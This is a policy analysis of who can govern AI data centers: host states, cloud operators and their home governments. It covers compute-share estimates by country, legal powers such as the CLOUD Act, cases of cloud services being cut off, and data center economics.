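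Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue more broadly that hosts have power because they can tax and regulate the data centers on their territory and control who has access to them. A host government can also require cloud companies to work with local partners and to keep certain data in the country. They think the states where the leading AI developers are based have the first claim to set the rules, but hosts will also have a substantial say over which safety evaluations developers must carry out and which uses are allowed.

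The operator's investment gives the host much of this leverage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data center with recent Nvidia chips brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so even a short closure would be expensive. The operator can't move the building or the power connection, but about 80 percent of the capital cost is for computing equipment, which it could move to another country if the host let the equipment leave.

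They also compare hosts to the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organization. They argue that a country or bloc with a meaningful share of the world's AI infrastructure could gain similar power. Even a single-digit percentage would probably be enough to do real damage if the hosts could credibly threaten to take it offline.

The comparison with oil exporters has limits. An exporter can leave oil in the ground and sell it later, but unused computing time is lost, and chips lose value while they sit idle. OPEC governments usually own their oil, but a host often owns neither the chips nor the models. If one host closes its data centers, customers may move to another and take future investment with them. Barrett argues that a threat to punish must be severe and credible, and that it is credible only if the state making it would be better off carrying it out than backing down. A host that depends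 on foreign operators would often fail that test, except perhaps in a crisis.

The OPEC comparison also concerns a different danger from the weakest-link argument, which is about hosts that let the wrong customers use their chips. An OPEC-like bloc does harm by switching chips off, but a coalition that wants to restrain frontier AI might not mind much if a host closed its data centers. The comparison is a good reason for cloud companies and their customers to court hosts, but a weaker reason to think a safety coalition needs them.

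### Powers that a host cannot use

A willing host can still be a weak link if it lacks the people to do the work. In the smallpox campaign, some countries could not eliminate the disease on their own, so success depended on help from others, as *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett 2007) points out. The earlier chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods puts outside assistance at about $100 million and the benefits at about $1.35 billion a year. Governments still gave little beyond what the World Health Organization required.

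Technical help for hosts might be similarly worthwhile. Heim and colleagues say that workload checks will need regular updates as chips and training methods change, and that customers may disguise their computing jobs. A small host would struggle to keep up alone, and joining a coalition would hardly improve its inspections unless the coalition also provided engineers.

A foreign operator can also have control that the host lacks. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 775 data centers outside the United States and concluded that building locally does not guarantee digital sovereignty if foreign entities run the site. The operator may keep customer records and encryption keys abroad, so the host would learn little from seizing the servers. "Confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted while a chip processes it, could prevent even the operator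 from seeing the data. Heim and colleagues favor this technology because it would protect customers from governments that demand their secrets, but it would also limit what the host's inspectors could find.

Cutting the power affects every tenant in the building, so a host that wants to stop one training run while leaving a bank's systems online needs the operator to suspend a single account. The threat of a shutdown may persuade the operator to do that, but it is much less useful for directing what a developer does next, such as adding a safeguard to a model or running a particular test. Phillips-Robins and colleagues concede that a host "does not automatically control the models trained there".

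Hosts can bargain away some of their authority. A "data embassy" is a data center in one country that operates under another country's jurisdiction. Estonia and Luxembourg created the first one through a 2017 agreement, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia opened a public consultation on a draft law that would let foreign entities keep data there under their own governing law, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. But CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* says Saudi authorities would retain the right to intervene in at least one type of hub if its activity threatened national interests. A coalition that recruited such a host would need to know which powers the host had kept.

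### Cooperation and votes

A coalition may need a host to pass laws, admit inspectors and give orders to operators, but none of this requires the host to have a vote on the coalition's rules.

One way to get cooperation without a vote is the "club approach" that Heim and colleagues describe. Like Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, it makes chip sales conditional on oversight, in this case of cloud companies. It is modeled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Countries that ignore them risk losing easy access to the American banking system. Heim and colleagues caution that a chip club could hurt the US semiconductor industry and would work only while the United States and its partners lead in hardware.

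The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, combined threats with payments. Anomaly credits the protocol's trade sanctions, which took effect once enough countries had signed, with overcoming the temptation to stay out. The parties also agreed in 1990 to compensate developing countries for the extra cost of complying. For data center hosts, the equivalents might be a restriction on chip sales and an offer of technical staff. Barrett doubts that an ordinary treaty suits weakest-link goods, since they need universal participation and states are free not to sign. The WHO partly solves this problem by making its health regulations binding on every member that does not explicitly reject them.

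The best argument for giving hosts a vote is that the threat to withhold chips is weakest against the hosts the coalition most needs to influence. A host with a large installed stock can do the most damage by staying out, and it can also wait longest for the next shipment. Threats are also unlikely to produce good supervision. Officials who resent a rule can inspect slowly, warn a tenant in advance, or keep visitors out of sensitive sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that some large data centers run classified government networks, which makes inspections politically difficult. A government that helped write the rule has more reason to enforce it well. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that a version of the AI Diffusion Rule negotiated between the United States and its allies might be more durable, since it would give the allies a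 stake in common standards. But they want the coalition to be a loose network without a formal international structure.

A host could use its vote to weaken the rules for everyone. Suppose that C, the lax host in the earlier example, gets a vote and the three governments compromise on rules that catch 40 percent of violators everywhere. The coalition does better than before, even though A and B have loosened their controls, because developers used to go to C, which caught only 10 percent. But if C has only 2,000 H100-equivalents, too few for the forbidden run, the same compromise cuts the coalition's success rate from 90 percent to 40. And if C would have accepted the 40 percent standard in return for chips or engineers, A and B gained nothing by giving up their stricter rules. A vote is worth offering only to a host that is large enough to take the forbidden run and that the coalition cannot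 win over with a smaller concession.

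## The case that the cloud operator's home state matters more than the host

A coalition would not have to bargain with hosts over votes if it could govern data centers through the companies that run them. On this view, whoever can give orders to the operator controls the data center, wherever it is. The operator holds the customer accounts and usage records, and it can suspend a tenant remotely, even from another continent. The operator's home government can fine it, prosecute its executives or bar it from public contracts. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), which takes the host's perspective, similarly defines sovereignty as operational control, which means being able to observe a system, make decisions about it and act on them. A host with a foreign operator often cannot observe the system.

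The view is attractive because there are few large operators and most are American. Duffy reports in *America's Digital Empire Has a Trust Problem* that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud hold nearly two-thirds of the world cloud infrastructure market. Orders to an operator also cover chips that are already installed, unlike a refusal to sell new ones. Richardson and colleagues suggest that American operators may give Washington its second most far-reaching means of influencing AI abroad, after chip export controls. They expect the operators to matter more if other countries find substitutes for American chips.

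### Who runs the data centers outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how far this influence extends. During 2024 they searched for data center projects in 193 countries by asking the AI search tool Perplexity whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centers, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. When the tool found nothing clear, they turned to Google and industry databases. They took no data from the AI-generated summaries and reviewed every entry by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth about $360 billion. The wording of the question may have tilted the sample toward projects with government backing or a large foreign partner.

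The researchers counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services from it. They included well-known cloud companies by default, then checked each case and removed companies that had supplied only money or hardware. The default list includes Equinix, which mostly rents space and power to customers who bring their own servers. Such a landlord knows much less about the computing than Amazon or Microsoft does. Its role is closer to that of YTL, which owned the building in the Megaspeed case, than to that of Speedmatrix, which ran the chips.

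Few projects disclosed how many chips they had, so the study uses investment value as a stand-in for capacity. This assumes that a dollar buys the same computing power everywhere, although construction wages differ between countries and large buyers get discounts.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
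| Chinese company (including in China) | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than one in five projects, but those projects made up almost half of the total value. Chinese companies' projects outside China made up only 1 percent. Only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had both American and Chinese operators.

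### How much of the world's computing power US law could reach

To estimate total US reach, Richardson and colleagues added the computing power inside the United States to the part that American companies operate elsewhere. For the first number they used an estimate by the market research firm Synergy Research Group that 54 percent of the world's capacity is in the United States. That leaves 46 percent abroad, of which American companies operate 48 percent by value:

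0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76

The United States could therefore claim authority over about 76 percent of the world's computing power, or about 80 percent if the calculation uses the 56 percent share for AI projects.

The calculation treats every project with an unknown operator as if no American company ran it. Among projects with a known operator, which make up 64 percent of the value, the American share is 48 ÷ 64, or 75 percent. Using that share instead gives:

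0.54 + 0.46 × 0.75 ≈ 0.885

The gap of about 12 percentage points between the two results comes entirely from missing information about operators. The lower figure is probably too low in this respect, since some of the unknown operators must be American. The higher one depends on the unknown operators resembling the known ones, which is doubtful because a project's operator is more likely to be known if it is Microsoft or Amazon than if it is an obscure local company. Some of the projects were only planned and may not have had an operator yet.

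Both results could be too high. Chinese projects are hard to find in public sources, and the study records Chinese companies as operating only 5 percent of value, even with China included. If China really has 15 of the 46 percentage points outside the United States, and American companies run nothing there and half of the rest, US reach would be 0.54 + 0.31 × 0.5, or about 70 percent. Synergy's 54 percent also covers only "hyperscale" data centers, the very large sites that the biggest cloud companies favor, so it may overstate the American share of all capacity.

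Of the 76 percent, the United States gets 54 percentage points as a host state and only 22, or about 35 on the higher estimate, from its companies abroad. The figure is therefore partly evidence that host states matter, since the United States is the largest of them.

The data also stop at the third quarter of 2024, before companies announced many of the projects now at issue in Southeast Asia and the Gulf, including the 36,000-chip cluster planned for Aolani in Malaysia. If newer projects more often have local or obscure operators, the American share has fallen since.

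### Demanding data and cutting off service

A home government's claim of authority is useful only if the law lets the government act on it. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, distinguishes two American powers that critics often conflate. The "long arm" is the power to force a US provider to hand over data it holds abroad. The "kill switch" is the power to use sanctions or export controls to cut off the access or updates that a system needs to keep running.

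The United States can obtain data that its cloud operators hold abroad mainly through the CLOUD Act of 2018. Congress passed the act after Microsoft refused to give American investigators a customer's emails from a server in Ireland. It requires a provider under US jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data are in another country. If American prosecutors suspect a customer of Microsoft's data centers in Malaysia of breaking export law, they can serve a warrant on Microsoft in the United States and get the records without asking a Malaysian court or sending anyone to Malaysia.

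The act is much less useful for routine AI oversight. It lets investigators enforce warrants and similar orders in criminal cases, but it does not require cloud companies to report large training runs, and it does not let officials stop one. A government that wanted its companies to do the checks Heim and colleagues describe would need another law.

Richardson and colleagues note that China, like the United States, has passed laws that compel its companies to comply with government requests for data stored abroad. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires organizations and citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work. Beijing can therefore demand data from Alibaba's overseas data centers, just as Washington can from Microsoft's. A coalition without China could not rely on the operator's home state in these cases.

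A host state's law can forbid a cloud operator to do what its home state's law requires. Under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign court's order to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, although companies may sometimes have other legal grounds for the transfer. China's Data Security Law forbids organizations in China to give locally stored data to foreign courts or police without official approval. A company facing conflicting laws has to choose which one to break, and its choice will probably depend on which government can hurt it more.

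The CLOUD Act partly resolves conflicts between American orders and foreign law through agreements with other governments, beginning with Britain and Australia. If an order would break the law of a country with such an agreement, and the customer is a foreigner living outside the United States, the provider can ask an American court to cancel or change it. Richardson and colleagues expect the United States would likewise have to negotiate its claims over AI data centers with the host governments. This weakens the case for doing without hosts, since home-state law works most smoothly where the host has already agreed to it.

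Many governments remain worried about the act. In November 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told US diplomats to push back against these concerns, according to TechCentral's *US pushes back as the world tries to keep data out* (2026).

### Who decided to cut off the customer

Cloud and AI companies have withdrawn services from foreign customers in several recent cases. Three involve Microsoft, and the decision came about differently in each.

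In the most famous case, Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, lost access to a Microsoft email account in 2025 after the Trump administration imposed sanctions on the court. The Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked the account, but Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ended services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Microsoft (2025) said in a statement that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the official's disconnection. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft executive, then told British members of parliament that the decision had been the court's, according to the transcript in the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). When Martin Wrigley,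 one of the members, objected that Microsoft itself had cut Khan off, Milward replied that the court can switch its own users on and off.

US sanctions caused the account to be disabled, whoever disabled it, and the Dutch government had no part in the decision. The effects also went beyond one company. *It sure looks like the Trump administration is weaponizing sanctions* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the court, lost an Amazon account, the use of a credit card and Microsoft-hosted email after the US sanctioned her.

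The second customer was Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds 49.13 percent. Microsoft suspended Nayara's services in July 2025, after the European Union sanctioned the company. Nayara protested that neither US nor Indian law required the suspension (Oladimeji 2025, *Microsoft Cuts Off Cloud Services to Nayara Energy*). It petitioned the Delhi High Court, which issued a notice to Microsoft. By Nayara's account, Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing (WorldECR 2025).

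Here the operator's home state stayed out of the dispute. The pressure to cut the service came from Brussels, and the pressure to restore it came at least partly from Delhi, although Microsoft was also talking to the EU about keeping the service going, according to Lawfare. In an analysis for the Cross-Border Data Forum, law professor Theodore Christakis argues more broadly that several jurisdictions now have something close to a kill switch, often an indirect one. A global company has customers, staff and assets in many places, and any government that can threaten enough of them can influence what the company does.

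In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. The Guardian had reported that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith presented the cutoff as Microsoft's own enforcement of its terms of service and mentioned no order from the American or Dutch government.

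The Israeli case comes closest to what an AI regulator would want from an operator. Microsoft reviewed its own billing records, internal documents and messages without opening the customer's files, much as Heim and colleagues propose checking AI workloads. But it started looking only after journalists published the story, and Smith acknowledged that their sources had information Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments. Even when an operator can see suspicious use in its records, it may have no reason to look for it.

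In a fourth case, which involved AI models directly, the US Commerce Department blocked foreign users' access to Anthropic's flagship models in June 2026. The interruption was short and caused no losses, according to *Cyfrowa pętla na szyi Niemiec* (2026), a pb.pl article on Germany's dependence on American technology. The home government made this decision itself, and the block applied to users in every host state at once.

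None of these cutoffs required the consent of the state where the servers were, which is good evidence for the operator view. But the home government was behind only two of them, so control by the operator is not the same as control by its home state. The Microsoft cases also concerned email, office software and storage, and it would cost an operator far more to evict a tenant that has rented thousands of AI chips for several years. A small operator with one dominant customer might not survive the loss.

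### Local owners and sovereign clouds

A restricted buyer that wants to avoid American oversight will look for an operator whose home government is indifferent or friendly, rather than choose Microsoft. The average American share of the market is therefore a poor guide to whether such buyers can find chips. Megaspeed is from Singapore and Aolani's home is hard to establish, and a US government order to American cloud companies would not have covered either. Washington seems to recognize the difference between American and foreign companies, since its November 2026 chip rule exempts buyers headquartered in the United States.

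Local operators can still depend on American suppliers. Richardson and colleagues found that US companies operated projects worth 56 percent of the AI investment in their dataset, but had some role, such as operating, financing or supplying hardware, in projects worth 93 percent. Every AI project that disclosed its chips used American designs. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, relayed a CNBC report that in November 2026, after the new US rule, sellers of Nvidia chips told smaller AI cloud companies that they would not supply them if any capacity went to Chinese firms. These operators may be outside American jurisdiction, but they still need new chips. That power belongs to the suppliers, however, and has the same limits as any threat to withhold new chips.

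When a data center's operator is locally owned, its home state is also the host state, so a coalition that wants to govern the company through its home state has to win over the host. Locally owned operators account for at least 11 percent of the value in the dataset and 19 percent of the AI value, and probably for part of the share with no known operator.

Hosts can increase that percentage by requiring local ownership or by asking a foreign company for a "sovereign cloud", an arrangement that limits what the company and its home government can do from abroad. *Marco Rubio Tells Diplomats to Push for US Cloud Firms' Access* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that Rubio warned that France's cloud certification and a draft EU law could exclude American companies from some government contracts. Some hosts have instead offered data embassies, which allow foreign jurisdiction within the host's territory.

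Sovereign clouds use several kinds of protection, and each blocks a different power:

- **Encryption keys that the customer holds.** The operator can still obey an order to hand over stored data, but it can only provide an unreadable copy. The protection is weaker for data in use, because chips normally have to decrypt data to process them.
- **Disconnected operation.** The data center can run without a link to the foreign company, so a remote cutoff has no immediate effect. Milward told the British committee that Microsoft's version can do this for a period of time and for certain types of work.
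- **A local company that takes over in an emergency.** In November 2025 the German software company SAP agreed to keep Microsoft's services running for government clients of its Delos Cloud if a foreign government tried to cut them off, according to Bloomberg's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025).
- **Legal promises.** Microsoft has offered to defend its government customers in American courts. Such a promise may delay an order, but the company would have to obey if it lost.

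In October 2026 Microsoft expanded its range of disconnected services, customer-held keys and European oversight of its staff. Frontier Research's *Microsoft Is Putting Borders Back in the Cloud* (2026) points out that controlling a system's operation is still not the same as being independent of its supplier. A host may be able to keep a disconnected data center running through a political crisis, but the center will eventually need updates, spare parts and new chips.

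So far these arrangements mainly serve governments and sensitive industries, and no source describes one for a frontier training cluster. But they show how a home state can weaken its influence by using it. SAP and Microsoft made their agreement after the sanctions on the ICC, and each further cutoff gives foreign customers another reason to demand protection or leave. A coalition would therefore do better to reserve orders to operators for serious violations. It would also lose much of this influence if Washington kept using the same companies in unrelated disputes.

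### Inspecting a foreign site

The home state cannot enter a foreign data center without the host's consent, so it has to rely on the operator's own reports. This is a minor problem if the operator is honest and has a large business at home to lose, but a serious one with a company like Megaspeed, which US officials suspected of diverting chips.

Technical checks do not solve this problem. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses twenty ways of governing AI models while they are in use, including monitoring customers and verifying which model is running. Fifteen already have some commercial technology behind them. But Ansari concludes that this readiness depends on cooperation from the company running the models, and that none of the twenty is adequate if that company has the capabilities of a powerful state. A regulator in Washington that receives false logs from a data center in Johor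 would need someone to inspect the machines.

The host can also stop an operator from obeying its home government by threatening local staff with prosecution, forbidding the local subsidiary to carry out foreign orders, or seizing the site. Milward reassured the British committee about Microsoft's commitment to the country by saying that its infrastructure there "is not on wheels". He was talking about investment, but the point also applies when two governments are in dispute, because the company cannot move its buildings out of the country. The operator could lock the host out of its accounts and software, which might make a seized cluster useless for months, but a host with capable engineers could still install new software and put the chips back to work.

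## Where AI computing power is located and how easily it can move

A host government's powers matter to a coalition only if its territory has enough AI computing power. The case for recruiting hosts other than the United States and China therefore depends on how much computing power they have and whether a customer who loses access in one of them can get it in another.

### Shares by country

The newest estimates, from the research organization Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, put 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for the rest of the world. The estimates rely mainly on customs records, which are useful because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most chips have to cross a border. The US share is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*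 (何, 2026) reports that it reached 78 percent of new computing power in the first half of 2026.

Customs records show where chips arrive, but some chips are then shipped to other countries. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Estimates of computing power based on customs records will be too high for Malaysia and too low for China unless they correct for smuggling.

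The remaining 18 percent includes the other chip-supplying states. The European Union had less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI computing power in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Southeast Asia, the Gulf, India, Canada and Brazil therefore probably share roughly a tenth of the total.

*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch's July 2026 count of more than 60 very large AI data centers, either running or under construction. Together they represent about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27 percent of the AI computing power deployed worldwide, which implies a world total of about 44 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a total of only 17.1 million, probably for an earlier date. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports that the stock has grown by a factor of about 3.3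 a year since 2022. At that rate, it would rise from 17 to 44 million in less than ten months.

On these figures, between 3 and 8 million H100-equivalents are outside the United States and China. The forbidden training run in the weakest-link example needed only 50,000, so a coalition that wants to prevent such runs can't ignore the other hosts, even though their share is small. These hosts also matter to a coalition that wants to limit China's computing power. If Chinese companies rented a tenth of the 18 percent, they would add almost a fifth to what China has at home.

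### Why estimates of the US share differ

Richardson and colleagues based their estimate of American reach on Synergy's figure of 54 percent, but estimates that count only AI chips put the US share at about 75 percent. Both can be right, because Synergy also counts data centers that store files and run websites and business software. Cloud companies have spread that ordinary capacity around the world over many years, while the newest AI chips are concentrated in the United States. Suppose AI chips make up a quarter of all capacity, and the United States has 75 percent of that quarter and 47 percent of the rest:

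0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.47 ≈ 0.54

The estimates of AI computing power also weight chips by performance. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of the computing power, because many of its chips are less powerful.

The higher figure is the better guide for frontier AI. By that figure, 18 percent of the world's AI computing power is outside the United States and China. If American companies run half of it, US law could reach about 81 percent of the world total, with only 9 of those percentage points coming from data centers abroad.

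Epoch AI also keeps a dataset of individual AI clusters, which it describes in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). In May 2025, almost three-quarters of the computing power in the dataset was in the United States and 14 percent was in China.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Their share is close to the 72 percent located in the United States only by coincidence, since one figure measures ownership and the other location. A chip that Microsoft owns in Malaysia counts toward the companies' share but not the U.S. share.

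In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins counted locations instead of chips. In October 2023 they listed every "cloud region" (a group of linked data centers in one area) offered by six American and Chinese cloud companies, and recorded which of five Nvidia chips customers could rent in each. They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Customers could rent at least one of the chips in 101 of those regions, spread across 30 countries.

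China had 27 of those 101 regions and the United States had 22. Fifteen other countries offered the A100 or H100, the chips most useful for training, and the researchers called this group the "Compute North". Their governments could, for example, require an audit before a developer trains a model there. Thirteen countries in the "Compute South" had only the V100, a 2017 chip better suited to running finished models. Their governments could influence which systems companies run locally but had little influence over training. The rest of the world was a "Compute Desert", where these companies had no AI chips for rent.

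| Source | What it counts | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, customs data since 2022 | AI chips, weighted by performance | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| Epoch's cluster dataset, May 2025 | Known AI clusters, weighted by performance | About 75% | 14% | About 11% |
| Synergy | All capacity in very large data centers | 54% | Part of the other 46% | Part of the other 46% |
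| Lehdonvirta and colleagues, October 2023 | Cloud regions with AI chips | 22% | 27% | 51% |

The census gives the United States a much lower share because it counts a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with 100,000. It also leaves out private clusters and Google's own AI chips. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) similarly warn against treating an ordinary cloud region as a large AI cluster.

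The census is now most useful for showing how quickly hosts can emerge. In 2023 the UAE was in the Compute Desert because none of its three cloud regions had AI chips. Malaysia and Saudi Arabia each had one region with V100s. A coalition that had used the census to choose its members would have recruited the Netherlands and Ireland and overlooked the Gulf.

### Running and announced capacity

Some rankings greatly overstate the Gulf states' current computing power. Voronoi (2025), a data graphics site, put the UAE second in the world with more than 23 million H100-equivalents and Saudi Arabia third with over 7 million. The UAE figure alone is higher than Stanford HAI's world total. The numbers appear to come from TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, which used 746 clusters from Epoch's dataset, which includes planned clusters. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*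 used only the 482 existing clusters with known locations and performance. There, the United States has 77.6 percent of computing power and China 10.8 percent, leaving less than 12 percent for all other countries combined. The Federal Reserve (2026) also charts existing and planned clusters separately, and cautions that the Chinese figures are lower bounds.

Each host's current operating capacity is harder to establish. Voronoi's ranking lists about 188,000 chips for the UAE. Even if all of them were installed and were recent Blackwell chips, each worth about 2.5 H100s, they would equal 470,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2 percent of the 23 million in the same ranking.

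Trade data allow a rough estimate of Malaysia's AI computing power. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reports that Malaysia imported $4.9 billion in graphics processors in 2024 and $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025. The 36,000-chip cluster planned for Aolani would cost roughly $28,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the imports would amount to about 400,000 H100-equivalents, or 290,000 without the $3.2 billion that the trade gap suggests went to China. That is around 2 percent of Stanford HAI's world total. Some of the imports were probably not AI chips, and Malaysia has bought more since.

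Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists almost 24 gigawatts of announced projects in six countries. The table converts each country's gigawatts to H100-equivalents at about 2 million per gigawatt, a ratio derived from TRG's figures for the United States. Europe 2031 also expects countries outside the United States, China and Europe to have about 11 percent of the world's computing power by the end of the decade. The last column divides that 11 percent among the six countries in proportion to their announced gigawatts, which overstates their shares because other countries will have some of it.

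| Host | Running now, in H100-equivalents | Announced | H100-equivalents if finished | Share of world total around 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Up to 470,000 in 2025 | 5 GW | 10 million | 2.3% |
| India | No good estimate | 5 GW | 10 million | 2.3% |
| South Korea | No large site publicly known | 4 GW | 8 million | 1.9% |
| Canada | No good estimate | 3.6 GW | 7 million | 1.7% |
| Saudi Arabia | No good estimate | 3.5 GW | 7 million | 1.6% |
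| Brazil | No good estimate | 2.5 GW | 5 million | 1.2% |
| Malaysia | 290,000 to 400,000 in spring 2025 | Sites of several hundred megawatts | About 200,000 per 100 MW | Not in the calculation |

Saudi Arabia's announced projects would hold almost exactly the 7 million H100-equivalents that Voronoi lists for the country, so most of that capacity had probably not been built yet.

If all the projects in the six countries were finished, they would hold more computing power than the whole world had in mid-2026. But no single host would have much more than 2 percent of the world total by then, because the rest of the world is building too. By the customs measure, countries outside the United States, China and the European Union already have about 13 percent, so this construction might only maintain their share.

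The announced projects also compete for the same chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) finds that chip production now limits how fast companies can add AI computing power. Chip suppliers therefore strongly influence which of these projects become working data centers. If a host received no more chips and the world's stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year, a 2 percent share would shrink to about 0.2 percent in two years. Growth may be slowing, since *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Even if the stock grew only that fast, the host's share would fall to about 0.3 percent over the same two years.

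### What a data center is worth in ten countries

A host's bargaining power also depends on how easily companies could build somewhere else. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, modeled the value of the same 100-megawatt AI data center in Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, Britain and the United States. They assumed that a large cloud company pays for it in cash and fills it with Nvidia's GB200 systems. The model adds up twelve years of revenue, subtracts the costs of construction, equipment, electricity, staff and taxes, and accounts for how long it takes to get a site running in each country. It discounts later income and averages the results for grid power and temporary on-site power.

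The American version of the data center is worth roughly $10 billion. A one-year delay costs about $550 million, more than any local cost. Doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million, losing typical state tax incentives costs $338 million, and cooling the site in a hot climate costs only $60 million. Most of the money is spent on chips and servers, which cost about the same everywhere.

A major project takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the UAE and 24 in the United States, compared with 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The UAE therefore ranks first, with a value 3.5 percent above the second-place United States, and Germany ranks last. The order can easily change if these timelines change.

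| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| US projects finish nine months sooner | The United States overtakes the UAE |
| US projects take a year longer | The United States falls to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India |
| Indian projects finish a year sooner | India rises from fifth to second |
| UAE projects take 18 months longer | The UAE falls to fourth |
| A short Gulf war adds six months, 10% to building costs and some insurance | The UAE falls 1.7% below the United States |
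| A long Gulf war adds a year, 20% to building costs and more insurance | The UAE falls to sixth, 7.8% below the United States |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative because much of the relevant data is private. Their model leaves out Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and Brazil, and it assumes a 100-megawatt site, which is no longer large enough for frontier training. But the differences between countries are small enough that a company unhappy with one host would usually have several others to consider.

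*Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank paper (Lokshin 2026), similarly finds that the cost of producing computing power differs by only 12 to 20 percent across 85 countries. A lack of trust, finance and stable regulation keeps many countries with cheap electricity from exporting computing power. Customers therefore have fewer real alternatives than they would if only cost mattered, and their options depend on who they are. Lokshin includes geopolitical alignment among the things buyers want, and a Chinese company may feel safer in a country that an American company would avoid.

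In the Carnegie model, a 5 percent rise in revenue adds about 8.5 percent to a data center's value, which would make up for a delay of almost 18 months. A slow and expensive host with lax rules could therefore become attractive to operators if customers whom other countries turn away paid even 5 percent more.

### How long a host can hold out

If companies can replace a host's computing power within two years by building elsewhere, the host has less bargaining power than its current share suggests. Its bargaining power also shrinks as the world's stock grows. At the current rate of 3.3-fold a year, the world adds as much computing power in about a week as a host with 2 percent of the total has. This is hard to reconcile with the suggestion by Phillips-Robins and colleagues that even a single-digit percentage share could give hosts power like OPEC's.

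The chip shortage gives hosts back some power. Most new chips already have buyers, so a company that lost 100,000 chips in a seized data center could not easily replace them, even if it had an empty building ready in another country. A host therefore has the most power over a company that owns chips already installed there, if it won't let the company remove them. It has much less power over a customer who only rents chips and can leave when the contract ends.

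Because hosts can be replaced, each has less power on its own, but they are harder to govern as a group. If Malaysia tightened its rules, restricted buyers might move to Indonesia, Brazil or a country that has hardly any AI chips today. A coalition would have to watch everywhere a large cluster could be built, and the list would change every few years. It would have some warning of a new site, which takes about two years to build and needs a large power supply and thousands of chips from a few sellers. Moving a computing job to an existing data center is much faster. If another host has spare chips, a developer can copy its code and data there and resume training.

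### Work that has to stay near its users

Training is the easiest computing work to move because developers can do it far from the model's users. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts from cloud companies, research and policy, who said that developers elsewhere could usually send training jobs to the United States without much loss of performance, so cloud companies had little reason to spread their best chips around the world. The researchers offered two explanations for the concentration of chips in the United States. Chips might take time to spread from the American market, in which case other countries would catch up. Or the early American lead might sustain itself, because large clusters are cheaper to run in one place. The rise in the US share of new computing power to 78 percent fits the second explanation better.

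Location can matter when running a finished model, because a voice assistant responds more slowly if its server is far away, and sending large amounts of data abroad costs money. Data laws also require some work to be done in a particular place. One expert said that some European organizations needed to train large models on data that could not leave Europe. Cloud companies could not serve such customers from Texas or Abu Dhabi, however cheap the site.

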